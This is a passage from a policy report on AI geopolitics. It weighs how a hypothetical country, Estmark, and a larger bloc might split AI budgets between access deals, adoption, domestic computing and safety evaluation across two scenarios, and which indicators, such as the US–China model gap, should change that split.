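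In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) favours smaller groups whose members contribute complementary parts. French, Israeli, American and Swedish firms, for example, each make a different part of the optical technology for advanced AI chips. A group like that would be easier to form, and Estmark's component firm might fit into one. But a role in a supply chain would not guarantee Estmark access to a model.

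### States that keep both powers guessing

Tran is more hopeful about states that avoid committing themselves to either the United States or China. These "technological swing states" have useful technology and ties to both powers. Neither power can fully check the other's AI systems, partly because nobody can fully explain how the models reach their answers. Tran argues that this gives influence to countries whose audits and certificates both sides trust.

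South Korea's strategy is to delay. It is an American ally, but more than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024. When the United States restricted chipmaking equipment, Seoul negotiated waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. Singapore works with each power on particular tasks and offers testing and certification that others can use. India tries to change the subject of negotiations, as it did at the 2023 G20 summit by moving the discussion from security towards development.

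The Korean waivers are good evidence that delay can help, though Washington could still revoke them, and in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might. Tran does not claim that the three countries planned these strategies or that their position alone explains the results. The Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* describes similar behaviour, in which states work with either power when it suits them and build separate channels to reduce their exposure.

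### Which assumptions divide them

The case for alignment depends on the superpower keeping its side of the bargain. The June directive counts against this, since it made no exception for the closest allies. Brookings assumes instead that middle powers will keep their promises to each other, even when Washington offers one of them something better. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (Straits Times, 2026), Gideon Rachman doubts middle-power cooperation more broadly, arguing that these countries are already dangerously dependent and that AI will make their dependence worse.

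Tran's account holds only if both powers tolerate ambiguity. If Washington enforced the exclusivity in the draft letter, countries would lose more by delaying. Tran's approach also conflicts with Brookings's, because a country that keeps its options open is a poor partner in a coalition built on binding purchases.

The choice between Brookings and Carnegie again depends on how far ahead the best models are. Brookings thinks that control, reliability and operational data matter more than model quality in critical services. That is plausible when the gap is small, but in Chokepoint World, an attacker with a much better system might still defeat a power grid with a trusted but weaker one.

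### A mix for Estmark

Suppose research and existing contracts take up half of Estmark's $500 million AI budget, leaving $250 million to allocate. The table shows a reasonable way to divide that money in Chokepoint World and in Adopt for Advantage, where the two variables are reversed.

| Use of the money | Chokepoint World | Adopt for Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Access deal and larger component factory | $110 million | $10 million |
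| Adapted models, and training staff to use AI | $30 million | $130 million |
| Domestic computers | $50 million | $50 million |
| Basic security in hospitals and government | $45 million | $45 million |
| Evaluation team | $15 million | $15 million |
| Total | $250 million | $250 million |

Estmark should spend at least $150 million the same way in both scenarios. This is the total of the smaller figure from each row. In Chokepoint World, the other $100 million goes to access, because the component may be the only thing Washington wants from Estmark. In Adopt for Advantage, it goes to adoption, because several suppliers sell similar models and Estmark gains more by teaching nurses and clerks to use them well.

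The computers get the same amount in Chokepoint World and Adopt for Advantage, but for different reasons. In Chokepoint World, cut-offs are more likely, but the models Estmark could run at home would be much weaker. In Adopt for Advantage, the domestic models would be nearly as good as the best, but Estmark would seldom need them in an emergency.

The legal choices are also the same in either scenario. Estmark should recognise EU safety reports and require incident reports, because both take few resources. It should not train a frontier model. It can endorse the White House Accord if Washington asks for nothing in return.

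The difficult decision is when to spend the uncommitted $100 million. Expanding a component factory takes years, and a rival may copy the component in the meantime. If Estmark waits two years to see which scenario it is in, it may have nothing left to offer. It could pay for the expansion's design and permits now and delay construction, which would preserve the option to expand for a small fraction of the cost.

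### A mix for a larger bloc

Now take a bloc in which the largest developer earns $4 billion a year. If the bloc resembled twenty Estmarks acting together, it would have $5 billion a year to allocate.

| Choice | Chokepoint World | Adopt for Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Require documents, tests and incident reports | Yes | Yes |
| Delay a release until it meets safety conditions | Only for very large risks | More readily |
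| Fund an evaluation body of British size | Yes | Yes |
| Run models on domestic computers | For essential services | For most public services |
| Train a frontier model alone | No | No |
| Negotiate access | Urgently, and with Washington | Through ordinary contracts |
| Use joint purchasing | To win access and a place in the supply chain | To build local products on cheap models |

Unlike Estmark, the bloc can choose whether to impose strict release rules, because a developer would try hard to keep a $4 billion market. Suppose a rule would prevent $1 billion of harm but delay the best model by three months. In Chokepoint World, that model might be worth $2 billion a month more to the bloc than the cheap alternative, so the delay would cost $6 billion and the rule would not be worth having. It would be worth having in Adopt for Advantage if the difference there were $100 million a month,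 since the delay would then cost $300 million.

However, the harm is unlikely to be the same in both. Models in Chokepoint World would be more capable and perhaps more dangerous, so a delay there might prevent far more than $6 billion of damage. The bloc needs its evaluation body to estimate how much. A body as large as the British one would cost less than 2 percent of the $5 billion.

Training a frontier model alone makes little sense for the bloc in either scenario. In Chokepoint World, it would need one badly, but its $5 billion is about half of what Anthropic spends on computing in a quarter. In Adopt for Advantage, it could afford a competitive model more easily, but could also download one nearly as good. The bloc might reasonably join a much larger project in Chokepoint World if other governments had already committed money.

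### Signs that should change the choice

The most useful measure is the gap between closed and open models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind. It reports that tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. The index had recently changed its method, so some of that difference may not reflect progress.

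ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. Distillation is only one way they do this, so blocking it would probably add only part of that difference to the lag. Estmark could decide in advance to put the uncommitted $100 million into access if two tests, six months apart, both show a lag of more than 12 months on Estmark's own cyber and hospital tasks.

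A slowdown in the United States would not necessarily make cheap models competitive. ChinaTalk argues that if American developers held back each model for another six months of safety tests, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap between them might hardly change. Estmark would then be closer to Tiered Access than to Adopt for Advantage, and should keep negotiating.

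Estmark should also watch how developers release their models. If developers release more models only to approved customers, or start checking nationality reliably, a place on an exemption list becomes more valuable. GZERO Media's *What is the “AI race” anyway?* reports that some customers already see self-hosted Chinese models as more dependable than American ones because of the export controls. If American officials begin to worry about losing those customers, Estmark may be able to get better terms.

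Changes in diplomacy also affect the choice of strategies. If Washington sends the exclusivity letter, Estmark should get a written answer on whether shared testing with its neighbours would count as a conflicting initiative. A coalition becomes more credible when its members sign purchase contracts. By October 2026, 20 countries and the EU had jointly called for measures to control frontier models, but Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes their statement as just a call to action and notes that Britain had not joined it.

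Finally, Estmark should ask its component firm every year how long a rival would need to copy the part. If the answer falls from two years to one, the government should try to conclude its access deal quickly, even on worse terms than it hoped for.
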